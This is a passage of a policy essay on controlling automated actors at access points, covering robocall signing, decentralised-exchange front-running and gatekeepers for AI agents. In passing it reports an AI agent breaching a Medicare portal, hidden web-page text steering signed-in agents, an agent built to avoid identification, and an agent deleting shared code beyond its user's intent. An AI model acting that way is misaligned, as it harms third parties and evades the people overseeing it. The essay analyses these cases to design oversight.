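| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 30.1% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 3.3% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the tests for A or B | 8.3% |
| No signature | Nothing | 58.3% |

Most calls therefore arrived unsigned, more than four years after the main deadline for carriers to adopt the system. One reason is that the signed message travels only over internet-based networks, so a call loses it if any part of the route uses older lines. The largest carriers, however, signed and verified 84% of the traffic among themselves in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), a supplier of call-screening services. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* suggests that some carriers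 may send calls over old lines on purpose, to remove their own names from the calls.

A valid signature shows which carrier vouched for a call, but not what the caller intends. A scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can properly get an A attestation. The signature serves a similar purpose to the broker's identifier on a share order, but the liability behind it is weaker, since the FCC requires only that carriers take effective measures against illegal calls. In 2023 the FCC refused to penalise carriers for calls they should have known were illegal, because it thought holding them to that standard was unrealistic. In July 2026 it asked whether to reconsider.

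### A list of carriers and a duty to refuse the rest

The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. Every carrier must file its business details, state whether it signs calls, and describe how it keeps illegal calls off its network. Carriers may accept calls directly only from other carriers listed in the database. This rule also covers calls from abroad, and in April 2026 the FCC proposed to fine a US carrier, Voxbeam, for carrying traffic from an unlisted foreign carrier.

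This is close to compulsory passage. The FCC cannot supervise the people behind 471 million US phone connections, but it can keep a list of about 11,000 carriers. When it removes a carrier from the list, all the others must stop accepting that carrier's calls. On 2 September 2026 it removed 14 companies and gave the remaining carriers two days to start blocking their calls (FCC 2026).

Getting onto the list has been too easy. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes a company that uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of its plan for preventing illegal calls. The agency also suspects that some people file entries for carriers that do not exist, so that a company it has expelled can resume within days under one of those names. It now proposes to hold back suspicious filings before they appear in the database.

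The FCC has removed more than 1,400 filings since January 2025. Two orders in August 2025 account for 1,388 of them, and those orders removed carriers because their filings lacked required information. An incomplete filing may be a sign of a bad carrier or, equally, of a small one with no lawyer. The agency later let some companies back in provisionally.

### Did unwanted calls fall?

The long-term figures show little improvement. YouMail, which makes an app for blocking robocalls, counted just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, about 24% below that April's peak (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025). The number rose again to 4.35 billion in July 2026 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Of those, 2.13 billion were telemarketing calls or suspected scams, and many of the rest were probably reminders and alerts that people had agreed to receive.

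*Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group PIRG, said spam robocalls were at a six-year high in 2025. They averaged 2.56 billion a month, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 (The Independent). If PIRG and YouMail count the same kinds of call, YouMail's figure for July 2026 was about 17% below the 2025 average and almost equal to the 2024 average. That would explain why WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reported in October that unwanted calls were declining, since 2025 was an unusually bad year. WJR also reported that victims lost an average of $3,973 to scam calls in the first half of 2026.

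The removals of August 2025 do not explain much of this. Total volume had been falling since April, and it was rising again within months of the removals. It might have risen further without them, but there is no comparable country or group of carriers to check this against.

Of the 9,242 phone companies that PIRG examined, 4,084 had fully installed the system and nearly 3,000 had not installed it at all (News 12). The share with full installation was 44%, down from 47% a year earlier (CBS News). The FCC exempts some of the others, which are resellers that do not control the equipment needed to sign a call.

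### Signed calls from carriers willing to vouch

The signatures that do exist are also often unreliable. The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. TNS found that some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, which nobody can have a right to use. Smaller carriers had given an A to 57% of theirs.

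Several of these figures come from companies that sell caller verification and would gain from stricter rules. But they are consistent with the bankers' figures, and the FCC accepts that improper grades are common.

In 2024, for example, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave false A grades to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. Some brokers offering naked access had also relied on their customers' assurances.

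Resale also makes it harder to grade calls honestly. A carrier may sell service to a reseller, which sells it to another, so the company signing the call knows only the reseller it deals with directly. The FCC wants the company that deals with the caller to choose the grade.

Carriers' incentives are harder to fix. A broker that lets through a client's ruinous order may have to pay for it, whereas every carrier along a call's route is paid for the call and loses nothing when the person who answers is cheated. A company called SK Teleco appeared repeatedly in tracebacks, in which an industry group follows a suspicious call back from carrier to carrier. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the carriers taking SK Teleco's calls were told of its role each time and kept taking them. The FCC finally removed it in June 2026.

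The body that issues the tokens could have acted sooner against carriers that misuse them. It told the FCC that it had never permanently withdrawn a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. As far as the FCC knows, it has never suspended or removed a certificate issuer either.

### Why the weakest gatekeeper sets the standard

A scam caller needs only one carrier to accept its calls. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, so even if 99.5% of them vetted every customer perfectly, the caller would still have 54 to choose from. Improving the average carrier does little good while some remain lax, because scam callers move to the carriers that vet the least.

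A regulator would probably stop more illegal calls by concentrating on a few dozen carriers than by removing a thousand for incomplete forms. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data, and 45 for 90%. That is one company's sample, and new carriers would replace some of those expelled.

The carriers that accept calls from these few dozen are the natural place to apply pressure. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring every carrier to find out who owns the companies sending it calls, check their records, watch their traffic, and cut them off when a reasonable carrier would. A carrier that failed to do this would face a starting penalty of $2,500 a call, or $2.5 million for a thousand calls, which ought to exceed what anyone earns by carrying them. The proposal would also protect carriers from liability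 for reasonable refusals, since a carrier that fears being sued for blocking calls will tend to block too few.

The FCC has also asked whether carriers should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the carrier doesn't. An expelled company would have to persuade a bank to back it again before it could return under a new name, and the FCC would have some chance of collecting its fines. Honest newcomers would also have to pay for the letter. The FCC is considering exempting companies that have operated for three years.

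Another approach is to control who gets phone numbers. On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers (Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*). But numbers also pass through several layers of resellers, so a ban on direct access works only as well as the resellers' own checks.

None of this would catch a caller who gets real credentials. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and feeds calls into the network as if they came from ordinary phones. The carrier may have signed such a call correctly, because the number does belong to the SIM card. TNS lists SIM boxes among the reasons an A attestation has become less trustworthy.

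### Trading with no broker in between

A decentralised exchange is a trading venue run by a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, with no single owner. Anyone can send the program an order without an account, a licence or a broker. Uniswap, on the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known example.

In its simplest form, the exchange holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a formula:

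*tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = a constant*

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so a token costs about $1,000. If a trader pays in $50,000, the pool then holds $1,050,000. To keep the product of the two amounts the same, the number of tokens in the pool must fall to 952.4, and the trader receives the other 47.6.

Orders usually wait in public for a few seconds before they take effect, and a bot can use that time to carry out what traders call a sandwich attack. Suppose a bot spots this order and gets its own $50,000 purchase placed just ahead. The bot receives the 47.6 tokens the trader would have received. The trader pays the higher price the bot has caused and gets only 43.3. The bot then immediately sells its tokens back for about $54,750, a profit of $4,750 before fees.

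The trader's one good defence works like a price collar. Traders can set the minimum number of tokens they will accept, and the exchange's program cancels the trade if it would deliver fewer. If the trader set the minimum 1% below the expected 47.6 tokens, the bot could spend only about $5,200 without causing the trade to fail, and its profit would drop to around $500. The exchange's code enforces this control on everyone, but the trader or the trader's software has to choose the limit.

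Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, searched 32 months of Ethereum records up to August 2021 and estimated that bots had made $540.5 million. Of this, $174.3 million came from sandwich attacks, $277.0 million from arbitrage (buying on one exchange and selling at a higher price on another), and $89.2 million from closing out loans whose collateral had lost value. The total is a poor measure of harm because arbitrage keeps prices in line between exchanges and lenders need someone to close bad loans, while a sandwich attack only makes someone else's trade worse.

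### Looking for a gatekeeper

The website is the easiest part to regulate. Most people reach Uniswap through a site, and a US company, Uniswap Labs, runs the main one. The CFTC fined the company $175,000 in September 2024 because people could use the site to trade certain leveraged tokens. A website's operator can hide a token or block a customer, which protects people who wouldn't know how to trade without the site. But bots send their orders straight to the blockchain, so controls on the website don't affect them.

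Ethereum's validators are harder to avoid because no order takes effect until one of them includes it. Validators are computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions, one every 12 seconds. US sanctions tested whether they could act as gatekeepers. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency has come from, and many firms involved in producing blocks began leaving out its transactions. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that 46% of Ethereum blocks came from participants who did this.

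When nearly half of a network's gatekeepers refuse a transaction, it can still go into a later block. If refusals fell at random, a sanctioned user would wait 22 seconds on average instead of 12, and would have less than one chance in 2,000 of missing ten blocks in a row. Even if 90% of blocks excluded the user, the average wait would be only two minutes. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the program, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

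Ethereum has the same problem as the telephone network, but to a greater degree. An expelled telephone carrier has to find another carrier willing to take its calls, and that carrier risks a penalty. On Ethereum, anyone in any country can run a validator by putting up enough of the currency, so there will nearly always be one outside the regulator's reach.

Block builders look more promising, because there are far fewer of them. These specialised firms choose and order the transactions in a block, then bid for the validator to use it. Toni Wahrstätter, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, found that two of them produced close to 90% of Ethereum's blocks in October 2024. A regulator could identify both and forbid them to place a bot's orders on either side of someone else's.

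But builders earn much of their money from those bots, which pay for a good position in the block. A builder that turned them away could not bid as much, and the validator would normally choose a competitor's block. A national rule binding every builder, like the SEC's for brokers, might move the business to builders abroad or to validators that assemble their own blocks. Traders are not obliged to use builders, even though the business is now concentrated enough that builders resemble brokers.

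Some builders promise to keep customers' orders private and protect them from sandwich attacks. This helps people who know about the service and trust the builder. Everyone else is still exposed to these attacks, because the bots' operators have no reason to accept supervision voluntarily.

*Miners as intermediaries*, a 2022 Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Auer, Frost and Vidal Pastor, compares this reordering to front-running by a broker, which is illegal in ordinary markets. Most laws against front-running assume an intermediary who owes the customer a duty. The EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets does not apply to fully decentralised services with no intermediary, where rules that depend on one cannot be applied.

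### Programs that never ask for admission

Entry rules such as broker licensing, call signing and algorithm registration depend on someone who wants access presenting an identity that the gatekeeper can check and later refuse. They do little to stop a program that breaks in. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The defences against intrusion are secure systems, criminal law, and controls on the program where it runs.

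Some entry controls, such as India's fixed-address rule, also help with security. But that rule protects only one point of entry, and an intruder can look for others.

Telling an admitted program from an intruder also requires rules about what admitted programs may do. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two brothers with taking about $25 million from sandwich bots. The brothers ran validators, as anyone may, and allegedly exploited a flaw in the software between builders and validators to see the bots' orders early and rearrange them. Prosecutors called this fraud, and the defence called it a trading strategy against other predatory traders. The first trial ended with a hung jury in November 2025. On a stock exchange, the membership rules and the broker's contract would have settled much of that argument beforehand.

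## Choosing access points for agents on the open internet

Anyone who wants to control AI agents at the point of entry has to decide where that point is. In the stock market the choice was easy, because only broker-dealers could send orders to an exchange. On the open internet, an agent's actions may pass through a website, a bank, a company that filters web traffic and an AI company's servers, and none of their operators is in quite the same position as a broker.

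### Six conditions for a workable access point

Brokers could control trading programs because the share market met six conditions:

1. Every order has to pass through a broker. If one broker refuses a trader, the trader can only go to another broker under the same rule.
2. Orders share one format, so software can check them.
3. The broker loses money when its client cannot pay.
4. The broker knows its customer well enough to set a suitable limit.
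5. The broker can refuse one order without disrupting anyone else's trading.
6. One regulator has authority over all the brokers.

The two most important conditions are that agents must pass through the access point and that the gatekeeper itself suffers losses when it lets bad traffic through. If a check is optional, the programs that most need checking will avoid it. A gatekeeper that earns money from bad traffic will tend to let it through, as some phone carriers did. A regulator can more easily make up for the lack of the other conditions, for example by requiring gatekeepers to identify their customers or by agreeing on a message format with the industry.

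### How the candidates compare

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a television for no more than $400 and then post a review of it. Several kinds of firm could check what the agent does. The table gives rough ratings for the United States at the end of 2026, with brokers for comparison.

| Gatekeeper | Everyone must pass | One format | Loses money | Knows its customer | Can refuse one act | One regulator |
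|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers, for shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Websites that hold accounts | Only on that site | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Payment networks and their banks | Only to pay that way | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Issuers of agent credentials | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Firms that filter web traffic | Only on clients' sites | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
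| Companies that serve AI models | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

The shop can see each login, search, order and review on its website, along with the account's history. It can refuse any of these actions or suspend the account. It bears some of the cost of fraud and returns, though a fake review mostly hurts other shoppers. The shop knows who holds the account but may not know that an agent is using it. An agent can avoid the shop's checks by behaving like a person or by going to another shop. Each site's operator also sees only its own visitors, so an agent that posts the same false review on 500 sites may look harmless to every operator.

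A payment network receives the amount, the shop and the card details, but not the review. The customer's bank checked the customer's identity before issuing the card, and it can decline one payment without affecting others. When a customer disputes a payment, either the bank or the shop usually bears the loss, so both have a reason to be careful. Banks answer to different regulators in different countries, but the network's own rules apply to every bank and shop that joins. The big gap is activity that requires no payment, which includes most fake reviews, unwanted emails and mass sign-ups. An agent that does have to pay can sometimes use cryptocurrency instead.

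A credential issuer gives an agent a digital key or certificate that websites can use to recognise it. The issuer learns who applied and perhaps what the agent is for, but it learns what the agent does only if someone reports it. It can withdraw the credential, which stops the agent from using it anywhere, but it cannot block an individual purchase. An agent can avoid the issuer by not carrying a credential.

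Firms such as Cloudflare and Akamai stand between websites and their visitors and block traffic that looks automated. Because they serve many sites, they could notice the agent that posts 500 reviews. But it is hard to block agents without also blocking people. Suppose a site receives a million visits a day from people and 10,000 from unwanted agents, and its filter classifies 99% of each group correctly. The filter will block 9,900 visits from agents and 10,000 from people. An agent that uses an ordinary browser on a home connection is especially hard to detect, and some sites use no filter.

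A company that serves an AI model sees the customer's instruction and whatever the agent sends the model about each page, so it could notice an order for a $4,000 television. If it also runs the computer the agent works on, it sees what the agent does on every site, much as a broker sees a client's orders on every exchange. It knows who pays for the subscription and can refuse a step or stop the agent. But it loses little directly when the agent harms a stranger, and the agent's owner can avoid the company by running a downloaded model at home.

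Cloud hosts, which rent out computers, can switch off the machine an agent runs on, but they see little of what the agent does, and the owner can move the agent elsewhere.

No candidate meets all six conditions, so a regulator would have to choose an access point for each kind of action. Banks and payment networks are the obvious choice for purchases. For actions inside an account, the best choice is the website together with the company that hosts the agent, because the website can refuse an action no matter who built the agent, and the host can see what the agent does elsewhere. Posting on a public page that requires no account has no good access point. An agent that runs on its owner's computer with a downloaded model has none either, except the sites it visits and the banks it pays through.

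### Signed requests

Websites and hosts can divide the work this way only if a website can tell which company's agent it is dealing with. Browsers traditionally name themselves in a line of text called the user-agent string, which any program can copy. In *OpenAI Use Case*, a presentation to the engineers drafting a standard for identifying bots, Panero also rejected lists of known internet addresses because the addresses change too often.

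OpenAI's answer is to sign the requests cryptographically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its guidance for website operators, the process works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI publishes a set of public keys at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. When the browser asks a website for a page, it attaches a signature made with the matching private key, a description of the signature, and the address chatgpt.com.
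3. The website, or the firm that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website applies whatever rule it has set for ChatGPT's agents.

Akamai, Cloudflare, Vercel and the bot-detection company HUMAN all check these signatures automatically. Sites hosted on Vercel let the agent in by default, while OpenAI tells Akamai's and Cloudflare's customers to create a rule allowing it. Most site owners probably never change the defaults, so these firms have considerable influence over which agents can use the web.

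The signatures use a published internet standard, but the method of finding the right key is still a draft. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out that method for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The IETF's working group had adopted the draft by 1 September 2026. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which a bot's operator states its own identity, the bot's purpose and the expected rate of requests. A website could compare the stated rate with the real one but would have to take the stated purpose on trust.

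A website cannot reject every unsigned request the way an exchange can reject every order without a broker's identifier, because people's ordinary browsers do not sign their requests. Signing therefore only helps a website recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised.

A site that bans agents also gives operators a reason not to sign, because a signature makes the ban easier to enforce. On a site that admits recognised agents, a signature is useful to the operator because the filter will no longer mistake the agent for an attacker.

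The signature also identifies ChatGPT, not the person using it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as one that end users can control. A website that blocks the signature because of one abusive user therefore blocks everyone else who uses the agent. India's stock exchange has the same problem with the generic identifier that small traders share. To block only the abusive user, the website needs the operator's help.

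### How agents pay

Payment companies have done more to link an agent's action to a person. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts new ChatGPT buy button* describes its main device, the "mandate", as a digitally signed record of what the user told the agent to do. In the television example, the mandate could record the $400 maximum. If the agent spent $4,000, the bank and the shop would have proof that it had exceeded its instructions.

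A mandate turns a user's instruction into something software can check. It also provides evidence in a dispute, much as trading firms' records of instructions do. But it can prove only what the user agreed to. If the user signed a mandate for "a good television" with no maximum price, neither the bank nor the shop could show that paying $4,000 was a mistake.

OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, announced the same month, has a narrower aim. It lets shops sell through ChatGPT using their existing payment processors, and it gives shops only the data they need to complete the sale. The shop stays in control of the transaction. The two protocols are not direct substitutes.

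OpenAI followed in November 2026 with a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent can pay without seeing the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and the card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes. Hiding the card details is safer than typing a card number into the agent's instructions, because an agent that never has the number cannot leak it or use it elsewhere.

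The wallet also depends on companies that OpenAI does not control. To accept it, shops have to make sure they are not blocking agents by accident, and payment and risk systems have to recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate. Banks' fraud software has long treated automated purchases as suspicious, often rightly. A bank could start accepting payments from known agents and still refuse unknown ones, which would make the payment network a stricter access point than the website. But the protocols are voluntary, so an agent that has the user's card number can still type it into a checkout page as a person would, and the bank may see nothing unusual.

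### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's value as an access point depends partly on whether the law backs its refusal to admit an agent. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been litigating this in a US court since November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in the user-agent string, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

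The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over the Comet assistant is partly about what an agent is. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, while Amazon argued that an agent must disclose that it is an agent and accept the site's decision about access (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

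The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, cancelled that order on 4 August. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool.

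Digital rights groups had backed Perplexity. The judges drew much of their technical description from the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also signed. The American Civil Liberties Union joined another brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). The judges shared the worry that this reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

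The Ninth Circuit judges kept their ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as declining to establish "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. LinkedIn lost in the same court when it relied on the hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. As Ropes & Gray point out, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

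On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If evidence showed that those servers had contacted Amazon directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

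On 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use. A website can therefore still refuse any agent it can recognise. But at least for now, and for agents built like Comet, Amazon can no longer credibly threaten to use the hacking law against a company whose agent hides its identity.

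Contract law may hold the wrong party liable. Amazon's conditions bind its customers, so the shopper is most clearly in breach, despite probably never having read them. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, says Amazon might pursue users instead of Perplexity. He warns that people could face legal risks just for failing to check each site's permission, but he also sees a case for supporting a site owner that has clearly stated its wishes. Suing individual shoppers would do little to make agents safer, because shoppers did not design the agents and mostly cannot fix them.

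### An agent with its user's own login

OpenAI's dots pose a harder problem than Comet. A dot is an assistant that keeps working between conversations. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), it can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user gives it access to. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots, previously on its $100-a-month plan, to its $20-a-month plan. Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords saved in ChatGPT or in the password manager 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

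After the user approves a login once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The website receives a real customer's correct password, so every check on the customer's identity succeeds. If the dot then orders ten televisions or sends an insulting message to a seller, the website's records will show that the customer did it.

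This is similar to naked access, because the account holder's name is on every action, though the account holder does not see each one first. But a broker had capital, staff and software, and the SEC could order it to use them. Someone with a $20 subscription cannot run a risk department, so if the user were solely responsible, nobody would check the agent's actions.

Besides making its own mistakes, an agent can encounter hidden text in a web page that instructs it to do something its user never wanted, and it may obey while signed in to other sites. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI accepts that its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. The site that receives the resulting order cannot tell that text on another site caused it.

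OpenAI is best placed to check what a dot does. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so the company can follow it from site to site and stop it at any moment. The safeguards in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include a separate check before a dot acts, and users can also watch, stop or redirect a dot's tasks in the app. But OpenAI built both the agent and the check, so an independent check by the website or the bank would still be worth having. The SEC barred brokers from relying on a customer's own tools for much the same reason.

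Dots may face more legal risk than Comet. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company, according to a summary on Mondaq. If Amazon told OpenAI to keep dots out and a dot signed in anyway, OpenAI's computers would be contacting Amazon's directly, which Perplexity's apparently did not do. A court might still decide that the dot was only the user's tool. Ropes & Gray expects designs in which the user's device contacts the site to carry less legal risk.

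That gives companies a reason to run agents on users' own computers, which could make the agents harder to supervise. Perplexity could still stop Comet's assistant, because the assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers. If an agent ran entirely on the user's computer, no company could stop it by withholding instructions.

A separate login for the agent would solve much of this. Robinhood already does something similar by giving each trading agent its own account. A shop could link an agent's login to the customer's account and let the agent place orders of up to $400 but not change the delivery address. The shop would then be able to identify both the customer and the agent, and could cut off the agent without locking out the customer. This depends on the shop's cooperation, though. If the shop refuses all outside agents, customers who want to use one will keep sharing their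 passwords.

### What Congress has proposed

The main US AI bills of late 2026 would regulate developers and models, but would not require websites, banks or filtering firms to check what agents do. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

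One advantage of regulating models is that only a few companies can build the most advanced ones. But this approach resembles licensing trading programs and shares some of the same weaknesses. An evaluator cannot know which accounts and passwords each user will later give a model. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to putting developers in the broker's position, because it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company such as OpenAI would then lose money when a dot harmed a stranger, so it would have a stronger reason to check the dot's actions. The liability would be much harder to enforce when someone had downloaded the model and changed it.

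### Shutting out competitors

The strongest argument against giving websites more power over agents is that they already use the power they have selectively. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and an experimental agent called "Buy for Me" that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app (PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). But it has blocked Muse and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents (TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026)). Amazon also earns money from advertisements, which an agent may ignore. The Ninth Circuit said the order against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

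Amazon replies that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. These are reasonable security concerns, although Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, but this is mainly a commercial complaint, and customers may be glad to avoid those parts.

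A regulator could separate safety reasons for refusing agents from competitive ones by requiring agents to identify themselves and allowing large sites to refuse them only on published safety grounds. A site would have to apply the same grounds to its own agents. The SEC similarly applied the market access rule to brokers' own trading as well as their customers'. The regulator would still have to judge disputed refusals, because a site can usually find a security reason for excluding a competitor. Smaller shops could reasonably remain free to refuse any agent, since their customers can easily go elsewhere.

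### Anonymous use and small users

People can read most of the web without giving their names, and a rule that every agent must carry a credential could end that for anyone who reads through an agent. At present, all users of ChatGPT's cloud browser appear under the same name, so the signature doesn't identify any one of them. But someone who builds an agent and signs with a personal key is much easier to trace from site to site.

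*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a website separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit how often they visit, without linking any request to a particular sender. Systems of this general kind work like a book of tickets. The website can tell that a ticket is genuine and unused, but not who holds the book.

Anonymous tickets suit reading, where the main harm is too many requests. They are a poor fit for purchases or messages to strangers, because a victim may need to find out who was responsible. It would make sense to require more identification as the possible harm increases, from none for reading a public page at an ordinary pace to a verified customer identity for moving money. Public comments are a harder case, because anonymous speech is valuable but an agent can post thousands of comments under different names.

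Small users also face a practical burden. Panero told the IETF group that setting up keys by hand would not scale for many sites. The draft by Meunier and Major would let a website find a bot's key automatically, but a hobbyist would still have to create a key, publish it and persuade filtering firms that the agent is harmless. OpenAI has staff to do this and is already in the firms' directories. If sites admitted only listed agents, most people would have to rent an agent from a large company.

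One remedy is to exempt slow agents, as India does for traders who send no more than 10 orders a second. An agent that visits a few pages a minute could go without a credential, though someone could then get around the limit by running a thousand copies. Another is to let small users connect through a hosting company that signs for them and takes responsibility for their agents, as a broker does for its clients. The host would have to accept customers on fair terms and charge little, or hobbyists would leave their agents unsigned and try to pass them off as people.

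## Turning order checks into checks on an agent's actions

A bank, website or hosting company willing to check agents still needs rules for deciding what to refuse. Brokers had an easier task, because a share order is little more than a few numbers. An agent may send an email, buy a desk, change a program's code or fill in an insurance form. Software can count some features of these actions, but whether they harm anyone often depends on the meaning of the words the agent uses.

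### What software can check by counting

Most trading controls have an equivalent for agents, though the right numbers depend on the user:

| Trading control | Equivalent for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | Cap on total spending | $1,000 a day across all shops |
| Price collar | Refusal of unusual prices | No more than 50% above the last price paid |
| Maximum order size | Cap on the size of one action | $200 per item, 10 recipients per email |
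| Duplicate-order check | Hold on repeated actions | Same item from the same seller within an hour |
| Message limit | Cap on emails, posts or page requests | 20 emails a day |
| Repeated-execution throttle | Pause after a number of steps | 200 steps without a person's approval |
| Permission check | Lists of allowed tools, sellers and recipients | 12 approved sellers |

Some of these checks are weaker than the order checks they are based on. A share has a public price, so a broker can tell when an order's price is far from it, but nobody publishes a price for a used desk or a plumber's visit. Size is also a poorer guide to harm, because one email to the wrong person can get someone fired. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod points out that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, while the equivalent for an agent depends on where the agent works.

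Gatekeepers can also sort agents' actions by whether someone can undo them. Brokers had little use for this distinction because most trades are final. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, applies it. The agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go through a filter first. A gatekeeper can delay an irreversible action, such as sending an email, by ten minutes so that the user has time to cancel it.

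Permissions can also limit combinations of capabilities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* describes a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two high-risk capabilities in one session. Reading untrustworthy material is one such capability. If spending money and opening private files also count, an agent that reads sellers' web pages and pays for goods should not have access to its owner's private files in the same session. Software can enforce this limit without interpreting what the agent reads or writes.

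Fraud, harassment and deception, by contrast, depend on what a message means in context. "I'll be outside your house at eight" is friendly from a partner and threatening from a stranger, though its length and number of recipients are the same. Whether an agent has permission can also depend on what the user meant. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to clean up old "branches" (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

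### A purchasing agent with four limits

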